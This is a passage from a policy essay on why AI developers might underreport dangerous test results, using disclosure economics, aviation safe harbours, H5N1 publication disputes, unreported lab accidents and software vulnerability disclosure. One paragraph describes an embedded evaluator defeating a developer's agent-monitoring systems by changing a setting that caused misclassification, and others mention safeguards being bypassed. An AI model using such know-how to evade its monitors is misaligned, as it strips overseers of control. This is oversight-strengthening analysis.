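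*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. He can't lie, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. A seller with even one apple therefore gains by saying so.

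The same reasoning applies to AI developers if everyone knows that they have all tested whether their models can help someone make biological weapons. The developer with the safest model publishes its result to stand out. Regulators and customers then think worse of the others, so the developer with the next safest model publishes too. This continues until only the developer with the most dangerous model has not published, and others can infer from its silence that its model is the most dangerous. Economists call this process unravelling.

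*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for a salesman facing a buyer, or a regulated firm facing its regulator. The regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the firm withholds is very unfavourable. This result holds only if the regulator can detect that the firm is withholding something and communication costs nothing.

Grossman's argument also requires claims that someone can check, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is hard to verify. Some judgments in system cards, such as Anthropic's on whether a model can replace a rare expert, are more like the doctor's claim.

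### Two reasons why silence can pay

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model. A company with an excellent result still publishes it, but one with a middling result may decide that a slightly better reputation is not worth the cost. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing has a terrible result or an unimpressive one, so they judge it less harshly than Grossman's buyers would.

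A developer gains by testing or reporting less only if publishing a bad result brings consequences that the result alone would not. This happens when officials or critics respond to a published rating, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but leave alone a company that has published none. If officials restricted silent developers as readily as those that reported a danger, restrictions would give nobody a reason to hide one.

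Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that a company can also gain by staying silent when outsiders don't know whether it has any information to disclose. Suppose there are 100 developers, each with a 30% chance of having a dangerous model, and half of them test. Of those 50, 35 get a good result and publish it, and 15 get a bad one and say nothing. The 50 that did not test also say nothing, and about 15 of them have dangerous models. So 30 of the 65 silent developers, or 46%, have a dangerous model. Outsiders should trust a silent developer less than an average one, but the 15 that know their models are dangerous still look much safer than they are.

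Polinsky and Shavell (2010) write in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that companies that don't disclose the risks they know about "ride on the coattails" of those that don't know. An AI developer can do this whenever its system card omits a test and readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or left out the result.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

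The obvious remedy is to make companies publish what they know, but a company can then avoid publishing bad news by not looking for it. Polinsky and Shavell, who study the economics of law, show this in a model where each company decides whether to pay to find out how harmful its product is.

Suppose that a test has a 30% chance of a bad result. A good result is worth 20 to the developer, perhaps in millions of dollars of extra sales, and reporting a bad one costs it 100. A developer that does not test gains and loses nothing. If the developer must publish every result, the test is worth

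0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = 14 − 30 = −16

and the developer does not run it. If it can bury a bad result without arousing suspicion, the test is worth 14 and the developer runs it. (The cost of running the test would reduce both figures.)

With these payoffs, a developer that must publish will test only if the chance of a bad result is below one in six. The duty to publish therefore discourages testing most where a danger is most likely.

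In reality, silence usually arouses some suspicion, which gives developers more reason to test when publication is voluntary. If every silent developer loses 10, one that tests can expect to gain 11 (14 minus 3) and one that doesn't test loses 10, so testing now leaves a developer better off by 21.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information is worth less to a company under a duty to publish than under voluntary disclosure, but it always has some value because the company can adjust its price to what it learns. The example above gives a negative figure because a bad result brings heavy losses beyond the lower price that informed buyers would pay. Polinsky and Shavell also show that a company may test too little even without such losses. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a company under a duty to publish receives only half of what its information is worth to society.

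They conclude that either rule can be better for society. The main advantage of letting companies keep quiet is that more of them test, so more good news reaches buyers. This argument is weaker for dangerous AI models than for most consumer products, because officials most need the bad news and the victims of an attack may not be customers. But an unpublished result may do some good that their model leaves out, since a developer that knows about a danger can quietly strengthen its safeguards.

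In the basic model, the choice between the two rules makes no difference if a company must compensate everyone its product harms, however careful it was. Buyers then don't need to know the risk, while the company wants to know it to set its price. The liability rule in the proposed SAFE AI Act would go part of the way towards such full liability. But no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes, so even full liability would give developers too little reason to look for those risks.

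### Five ways to report less danger

A developer can underreport by skipping a test, running a weak one, judging a result to be below its threshold, delaying publication, or leaving a result out.

Weak tests are especially attractive to a developer that must publish. Suppose the developer gives the model less time and fewer tools, the chance of a bad result falls from 30% to 10%, and readers don't notice the change. The test is now worth 18 minus 10, or 8, to the developer. A developer that would have refused a rigorous test has good reason to run this one and advertise the result.

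It is easier to prove that a developer left out a result than that it chose a weak test. An omitted result leaves behind files and employees who remember it, while a weak test may leave no evidence that the model could have done better. A finding that a model falls just below a threshold can also depend on how the developer interprets its own framework. If regulators punish only omissions, they give developers a reason to choose tests that won't produce bad results.

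All five choices can also have innocent explanations. Rigorous biological tests take up a lot of experts' time, and a developer may delay publishing a cyber result until a software maker has fixed the flaw. To judge the motive, outsiders need to know which tests the developer considered and when it learned the results.

### When reporting a bad result pays

Once a developer has a bad result, it gains by reporting it if

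cost of reporting < (chance of exposure × penalty if exposed) + benefit of candour.

The penalty covers everything the developer would lose if someone else revealed the result, including any restriction that would have followed an honest report. Suppose the developer would lose 100 by reporting, values candour at 10, and faces a penalty of 300 if exposed. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is 60. Adding the value of candour gives 70, which is less than 100, so the developer keeps quiet. With a 40% chance, the total is 130, so the developer reports.

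Small fines therefore do little to deter a developer when exposure is unlikely. A developer that expected an honest report to cost it $50 million would not report just to avoid a single $1 million fine in California, even if exposure were certain. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million. A 10% chance of that fine is an expected loss of $60 million, which is more than the cost of reporting and enough to change the decision. Lawsuits and lost trust add to the penalty in both places.

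The incentive to hide a result also varies with the danger, and is probably strongest for biological weapons. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days, so a developer that hides a weak safeguard runs a high risk of exposure. But few outsiders have the experts and permissions to repeat a demanding biological test. Reporting a model's biological dangers also attracts few customers, unlike reporting its hacking skills.

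### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Effect on the developer's calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests | Makes it costly not to test | A developer can pass a narrow test and look no further |
| Outside evaluators | Makes weak tests and buried results harder to get away with | They depend on the developer for access |
| Audits | Raises the chance of exposure | They often come late |
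| Whistleblower protection | Raises the chance of exposure | Employees cannot reveal a danger that nobody looked for |
| Confidential reporting | Lowers the cost of reporting, since rivals and attackers don't see the result | Officials can still restrict the model |
| Safe harbour | Lowers the cost of reporting by waiving some penalties | It may protect negligence |

Audits and whistleblower protection, which some state laws already provide for, make it harder to hide a bad result. On their own, they can also discourage testing, because a test is again worth minus 16 to a developer that expects any bad result to become public. Reducing the developer's loss from reporting a bad result avoids this problem. In the example, testing is worthwhile even under a duty to publish once that loss falls below about 47.

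Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would not reduce testing if the government could perfectly regulate the tests. Requiring tests would also make a developer's silence stronger evidence that its model is dangerous. If 90 of the 100 developers tested instead of 50, and those with bad results still said nothing, 81% of the silent developers would have dangerous models.

But regulators know less than companies about what to test. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, and not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test for fire resistance, but not for how poisonous the smoke is. A required AI test could leave similar gaps, and would go out of date faster.

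Outside evaluators can look for dangers that the rules do not mention. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting these evaluators work inside a developer, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. This has happened twice. In one case, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one setting caused the systems to misclassify agents' activity, which made them much less likely to monitor it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

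METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to stay permanently, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could remove only sensitive information. The evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the developer's board and eventually to the government. This would make it much harder for a developer to choose a weak test or hide a result.

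They acknowledge that if participation is voluntary, evaluators may expose careful companies to legal and reputational risks that others avoid. A court might also order a company to hand over an evaluator's report, as one ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's analysis of a data breach. One remedy they mention is an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. That might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them withhold results again. If developers have this right, evaluators should at least be able to announce that a developer has used it.

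A developer may disclose less if it expects outsiders to inform the public anyway. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that when disclosure is costly, better outside information can leave an audience worse off. This is a reason to give evaluators the developer's full results as well as let them run their own tests.

Confidential reporting is easier to arrange. In their paper on internal use of AI, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders and publish only summaries, or publish the details after a short delay. Rivals would then learn less. Candour can also benefit a developer directly. When Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, the testers found weaknesses that the companies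 used to improve their safeguards. But confidentiality does little for a developer that mainly fears the regulator, because the regulator still sees the report. A safe harbour addresses that fear by protecting those who report a problem from some or all of the penalties for it.

### How American aviation protects people who report mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

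In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began inviting pilots and others to report such incidents. It promised not to use the reports against them, but many distrusted a regulator that could punish them. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. Reynard directed the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

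Someone who makes a mistake sends NASA a report with a detachable strip carrying their name. NASA's analysts may telephone the person for more details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof that the person reported, keeping no copy. The analysts remove anything that could identify those involved and report urgent hazards to organisations that can fix them.

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" prevents the FAA from using the report as evidence in an enforcement action. "Transactional immunity" protects the person from punishment even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it can still find that the person broke a rule, but will not fine them or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

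- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found them to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- They reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

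The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Many reporters were admitting their own mistakes. When the system had received about 297,000 reports, Reynard wrote that more than 70% of them described human errors.

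These figures do not show how much of the reporting was due to the waiver of penalties. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, and reporting grew enormously over the following decades. Reynard thought a reporting system could succeed without protecting people from penalties for the acts they report (transactional immunity), but not without keeping their reports from being used against them (use immunity). That suggests people care most about the second protection.

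The system also has limits. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports about a problem is a poor measure of how common it is.

Protecting AI developers this way would be harder. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands, but only a few companies could have produced a result about a leading model, and the details might identify which one. Pilots also mostly report mistakes they have already made, whereas a developer may be reporting a danger in a product it still sells. Even a regulator that promises not to fine the developer cannot responsibly promise to leave the model on sale, so a safe harbour can remove only some of the developer's reasons not to report.

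### Whether a safe harbour protects negligence

Critics of safe harbours worry that a careless company could report its failures, escape punishment and carry on as before. Southwest Airlines did something close to this in 2007 under a different FAA programme, which let airlines avoid penalties by disclosing their own violations.

After part of a Boeing 737's fuselage came off in flight in 1988, the FAA required airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks. *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes how Southwest told its FAA inspector that it had missed these inspections. He did not ground the 46 affected aircraft, and he encouraged the airline to make a formal disclosure so that it would avoid a penalty. The aircraft made 1,451 more flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers.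 When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

Southwest had used the programme for similar violations before, and the FAA had accepted its disclosures without checking that it had fixed the underlying problem. The Southwest manager who handled them was a former FAA inspector who had reported to the same official and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency. Two FAA inspectors blew the whistle. The agency removed one from oversight work for five months after an anonymous complaint, which the investigation never substantiated. The FAA later proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million.

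The watchdog recommended that a second official approve each disclosure and that inspectors check that the airline had corrected the cause, but it did not recommend ending the programme. It also proposed a waiting period before former inspectors could act as an airline's contact with the FAA, and an independent office to investigate employees' safety concerns. The FAA accepted most of the recommendations but only partly agreed to the independent office.

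In 2014 the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* called for more improvements to the programme. A later FAA investigation found that the office overseeing Southwest had accepted several ineligible events, including two accidents in 2019.

The best reply to the critics is that the Southwest case supports strict conditions. The airline kept flying aircraft it knew it had not inspected, which no safe harbour should cover. NASA's system excludes deliberate violations. The FAA can also still record a violation when it waives the penalty, so a second one within five years is not protected. The system does protect some careless mistakes, because these are usually inadvertent. The FAA accepts this in return for learning about hazards that people might otherwise hide. This is worthwhile only if someone then fixes the hazards, and the FAA's record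 with Southwest shows that a regulator may not insist on it.

A safe harbour for AI developers could have similar conditions. Suppose a developer discovers a month after release that a faulty set-up had weakened its biological test, and that the model had crossed its threshold. If the developer reported this within ten days and restricted the model immediately, the regulator would waive the fine. The regulator could still demand stronger safeguards, and could impose the full fine if the developer had known about the fault before release or kept selling the model without restrictions after discovering the error.

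How much the safe harbour would help depends on how much of the cost of a bad result comes from penalties it can waive. If those penalties accounted for 60 of the 100 in the example, waiving them would cut the cost to 40, and a rigorous test would be worth 14 minus 12, or 2. The developer would then run it, even with a duty to publish. If most of the cost came from lost sales and restrictions on the model, waiving the penalties would not be enough, and the law would have to require the test.

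## What biosecurity shows about publishing dangerous results

Virologists and governments were arguing over whether to publish dangerous findings more than a decade before Anthropic announced Mythos. In 2011 two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and both wanted to publish their methods. US advisers asked them to leave out details, the Dutch government demanded an export licence, and American officials later restricted funding for similar work. There is also some evidence from biology of what a terrorist group learned from public warnings, and laboratories have a long history of failing to report accidents.

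### The advisers who changed their minds

The H5N1 flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds. It did not spread between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin made versions that spread between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he said his team had "mutated the hell out of H5N1". So before the government's advisers had seen a manuscript, other scientists and anyone who read the news knew that such a virus could be made.

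The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded Fouchier's work, sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research that others could misuse. The board had no legal power over publication. Its members spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On November 21 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that could help someone make the virus.

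The board wanted governments to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat without teaching anyone how to create one. Similarly, Anthropic's cards report that a model can help with known biological weapons but leave out the model's answers.

Four months later the board reversed itself. A meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) had favoured full publication, and both groups had revised and clarified their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority gave three main reasons:

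- The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term.
- Knowing which mutations mattered could help countries watch for dangerous strains.
- Foreign partners might stop cooperating on flu if the United States seemed to be withholding useful information.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus looked as dangerous as the natural strain and that his paper could be misused soon. They also doubted that health agencies could use the data, since existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a new strain before it spread. They were less worried about Kawaoka's work because he had used less virulent strains.

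The two sides mainly disagreed about what these viruses could do. Even the majority wrote that Fouchier's paper should leave out information that would enable someone to build a virus both lethal and airborne.

All the members also wanted a secure way to give sensitive findings only to people with a legitimate need for them. Without one, redaction would have kept the methods from the health officials they were supposed to help. American law made such sharing harder. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* points out that unpublished research in the United States falls under export control, so a scientist may need a licence even to discuss it with foreigners. Full publication removes that requirement, so a scientist could face more legal trouble for sharing a dangerous method with a few trusted colleagues abroad than for publishing it.

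### The Dutch demand for an export licence

On March 7, 2012, the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about his virus outside the European Union, as CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. The government relied on a 2009 EU regulation on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulation listed H5 bird flu viruses and treated emailing technical information abroad as an export. According to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017), this was the first time a scientist in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

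The regulation exempted "basic scientific research". Fouchier claimed the exemption, but elsewhere he had described the work as a search for ways to prevent or treat bird flu. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who worked on biosecurity policy, told Arms Control Law that this was "not so coherent". Basic research is hard to distinguish from applied research in a field where researchers plan practical uses from the start.

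Fouchier stopped discussing details of his work at meetings and held back his revised paper. He told NPR that "export control indeed is the reason" (*Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo*, 2012). The Dutch government would be unable to stop publication once he submitted the paper to *Science*, an American journal protected by the US Constitution. He risked up to six years in prison if he submitted it without an export licence. He applied for one under protest, and the government granted it in late April. Kawaoka's paper appeared on May 2 and Fouchier's on June 22 (European Society for Virology, 2015), and the licence dispute probably accounts for much of that seven-week delay.

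Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because the centre had applied for and received the licence, which left nothing to decide. It did not settle whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence for it. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the judgment left its export-control system in place.

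This case resembles the US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both governments wanted to stop something quickly and had few other legal tools. Van der Bruggen (2015) writes in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that an export licence was "seen as the only instrument available" in the Netherlands. The Dutch government gave permission, and the US government withdrew its order, before a court could decide whether the law covered what they had restricted. Later scientists and developers therefore still don't know whether the law covers such work.

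The Dutch government had a stronger legal basis than the Commerce Department in one respect. Its regulation had named H5 viruses years before Fouchier wrote his paper, while Commerce imposed a new restriction on one company by letter. But the Dutch decision to allow publication was harder to undo than Commerce's decision to lift its controls on Fable, which Commerce could restore if Anthropic broke its promises. The Dutch government could not recall the method once every virologist could read it.

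Enemark argues that officials needed an option between refusing a permit and allowing full publication. He proposes a "targeted export" permit that would let a scientist send the findings to selected recipients. This would fill the gap that the American advisers had identified, although researchers whose careers depend on publications would lose some of the reward for their work.

### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

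In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of H5N1 research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February 2013 the US health department issued rules for funding such experiments. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes these rules as the model for later policies. A project had to meet seven conditions, including that the same virus could evolve naturally and that no safer method could answer the question. Officials above the funding agency then decided whether the project could go ahead.

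The 2013 rules also required that researchers expect to share their results broadly. Government-wide guidance in 2017 instead called for results to be "responsibly communicated", because sharing them widely might sometimes make misuse easier.

Between those two policies, the government stopped funding some of the research. In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved creating a more dangerous virus, but in October the White House paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous. A laboratory that admits an accident can thus bring restrictions on researchers who had nothing to do with it, so researchers across a field have some reason to dislike such admissions.

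The health department ended its pause in December 2017, but over the next seven years it reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and rejected the fourth. Epstein contrasts this with a survey in which biosafety staff were asked whether their institutions did research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Of 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Some may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the narrow official definition. If respondents understood it, most of this research was escaping review. The survey cannot show that anyone hid a project, but officials can conclude little from a low number of reports when researchers and their funders decide which research meets the definition.

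The government replaced its rules again in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy, and in July 2026 the administration published the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. Those consequences can include an information hazard, which is a risk from the spread of true information. An experiment could therefore lose funding partly because of what others could learn from its results.

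Scientists must state in writing whether their proposed work meets the definition. A new federal review body examines borderline projects. Each year, it may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists said their work did not meet the definition. If a funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop it immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. Scientists and their institutions can both lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years for failing to "recognize and report" the danger.

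A duty to report can encourage people not to look, as the previous section described. The word "recognize" weakens that incentive, because a scientist who never checked could still be punished. But scientists also have a strong reason to judge a project just below the policy's threshold, since a project above it gets no money. The audits make that riskier, provided that the reviewers have enough time and expertise to disagree with the people who designed the experiment.

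The policy does not yet ban privately funded research, and it generally does not restrict purely computational work. Its publication rules are mild. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and journals "could consider" extra review.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported tighter controls, said the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

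Some evidence suggests that earlier rules had already discouraged research. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, a 2025 review, argues that cautious oversight and public hostility to virology prevent or deter scientists from studying how the H5N1 virus now spreading in cattle could evolve. The claim is plausible, though the review gives no count of abandoned projects and virologists have an interest in looser rules.

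### Horsepox and 40,000 toxic molecules

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans described in *PLOS ONE* how they had built horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions before vaccination eradicated it. The group wanted a better vaccine, but critics objected that the paper showed others how to recreate smallpox without a sample of the virus.

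*A Holistic Assessment* replies that the paper is not a recipe for smallpox, that much of the information was already available, and that only experienced scientists could follow the methods section. It concedes that the paper offers those scientists general guidance. This reasonably answers the fear that an amateur could make smallpox at home, but it is less reassuring about a government or group with trained virologists, who have the skills to use such guidance.

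A 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* was more like a system card. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for drugs. The company's software normally rewards molecules that may treat a disease and penalises those likely to be toxic. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX.

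The company made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as predicted or how many a chemist could produce. The paper showed that a commercial tool could generate candidates, but it did not list the new ones. The paper also suggested that developers of such tools offer them through a controlled online service, as OpenAI was doing at the time with its language models.

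The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had prompted the experiment by inviting the company to speak at a conference about how its technology could be misused. In this case, the people who gave the warning officials had asked for suffered no obvious penalty, and no government is known to have restricted the company or its software afterwards. But the company was small, and its software was not a product that millions of people could immediately use to make the molecules, so officials had much less to restrict than they did with Fable.

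### What al-Qaeda took from its enemies' warnings

In late 2001 reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It contained an April 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. He wrote that the group noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make from available materials.

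This is unusually direct evidence that public warnings can interest an attacker. Al-Qaeda followed up by recruiting a Pakistani microbiologist and later Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a degree in biology. According to the 9/11 Commission, Sufaat spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The American invasion ended that work in late 2001, and there is no public evidence that the group ever produced an anthrax weapon.

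The warnings gave al-Qaeda a goal but not the ability to reach it, and the claim that such weapons were easy to make was wrong for this group. The memo is also one man's account of why he was interested. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and that attack could have given al-Qaeda the same idea even if Western officials had said nothing.

The memo gives AI developers a reason to be careful about saying how easy a weapon has become to make. A card that reports how much help a model gave trained testers, and where their plans still failed, is more useful to a regulator than a general warning that anyone could now make a weapon. It may also be less attractive to someone like Zawahiri. Keeping quiet about the whole subject would do less good now than it might have in 1999, because would-be attackers have since heard many such warnings about AI.

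### A method or a product

A scientific paper can contain the dangerous information itself. Someone with a laboratory, a virus and a great deal of skill could follow Fouchier's methods without his help. If a card reports that Claude can help with a known weapon, a reader still needs access to Claude and has to get past its safeguards. Anthropic can strengthen those safeguards, close an account or withdraw the model, as it did with Fable. The argument for removing details from the H5N1 papers is therefore much weaker when applied to a card's scores and conclusions.

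It is about as strong when a developer would be publishing a method. A stranger can copy a working jailbreak or a weapon plan that a model wrote during a biological test. The NSABB's first recommendation suits these cases well, and developers can follow it more easily than virologists could in 2012 because developers already have testing agreements with governments.

Open-weight models are closer to the H5N1 papers than to Fable, because nobody can recall them after release. Officials who want to prevent misuse have to act before then, as the Dutch government tried to do with Fouchier's manuscript. But the danger comes mostly from the weights, so censoring the model card would only leave hospitals and other defenders less informed about a model that attackers could download anyway.

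Virologists also had a different motive from AI developers. Fouchier fought to publish his H5N1 findings because papers build a scientist's reputation and the findings weren't about a product he sold. The H5N1 disputes show how governments respond to people who want to disclose too much. Laboratory accidents better show what happens when disclosure hurts the person who has to make it.

### Accidents that laboratories did not report

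American laboratories that work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, officially called select agents, must tell the government immediately if someone is exposed outside the normal protective barriers or if an agent escapes. They must then send a written report within seven days.

NIH has separate rules for institutions it funds that work with genetically engineered material. They must report serious accidents and illnesses within 30 days, according to NIH (2026). They must report certain exposures immediately, including possible exposures at the two highest levels of laboratory containment. In August 2026 the agency proposed extending its policy to natural human pathogens and toxins. The public can obtain the current reports under the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists and neighbours may learn of accidents that an institution reports to NIH.

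In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after helping to clean a chamber used for experiments with airborne *Brucella*. Because the bacterium was a select agent, the law required the university to report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but it did not. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, uncovered the case in 2007 by requesting the university's records. It also found that other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The CDC suspended the university's research on select agents, and in 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

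If the university had reported the infection on time, it might have faced an inspection and some embarrassment. Instead it concealed the infection, and a whole research programme stopped for months. In the terms of the incentive model, the penalty for exposure was large, but the university's staff may have thought exposure unlikely. The infection nearly did go undiscovered, since the CDC's inspectors had not found it before a watchdog did.

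Nobody knows how many laboratory accidents go unreported, but an old survey found that laboratories would tell researchers about many infections they had never made public. In 1951 the microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike published the results of a questionnaire sent to 5,000 American laboratories. They counted 1,342 infections, of which only a third had appeared in the scientific literature. Because the survey measured publication and predates modern reporting rules, it can't be used to estimate how many laboratories break the law today.

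Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, examined the Texas A&M case in 2007. They concluded, among other things, that officials needed to identify and remove barriers to reporting so that laboratories could learn from each other's mistakes. A large fine increases the penalty for being caught, but it does not remove these barriers by itself, because a laboratory worker may still fear that an honest report will end an experiment or a career.

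AI developers can hide a bad test result more easily than Texas A&M could hide an infection. The infected researcher fell ill, a doctor diagnosed the disease, and the Sunshine Project could request records because the university was a public body. A dangerous result from an internal AI test makes nobody ill, and private companies don't have to answer public records requests. Outsiders would have to learn of the result through an employee, an auditor or a court order.

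## What software vulnerability disclosure shows

Software companies once hid security flaws, as Texas A&M hid a lab worker's infection. Hiding flaws became harder because anyone with a copy of a program can look for them, and researchers who found one began giving the company a deadline to fix it before they published. Governments then began to demand early notice too, and some want to exploit the flaws as well as fix them.

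### How researchers came to set deadlines

In 1988 a graduate student released a worm that crippled thousands of computers on the internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers could report a flaw to CERT/CC, which told the software's maker and normally kept the flaw secret until there was a fix. Some makers took years to fix a flaw, and others never replied.

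Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything they knew, sometimes with a working attack. Many used Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993. Makers could no longer ignore a flaw, but attackers learned about it on the same day as the makers. Some organisations took legal action. In 2005 Cisco sued a researcher, Michael Lynn, after he gave a talk on hacking its routers. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare system, although people at the conference already had the slides.

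CERT/CC adopted a compromise in October 2000. It would privately warn the software's maker about a flaw, then publish the flaw after 45 days even if there was no patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose a 90-day deadline when it started in 2014.

| Rule | What the maker gets | What the researcher gets | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report, no deadline | Unlimited time | No credit until the maker acts, and perhaps a legal threat | No details, but longer use of any flaw already found independently |
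| Full disclosure | No time to prepare a patch | Immediate credit | Full details before a patch exists |
| CERT/CC's 45 days | About six weeks to prepare a patch | A fixed publication date | Details after 45 days, useful against anyone without a patch |
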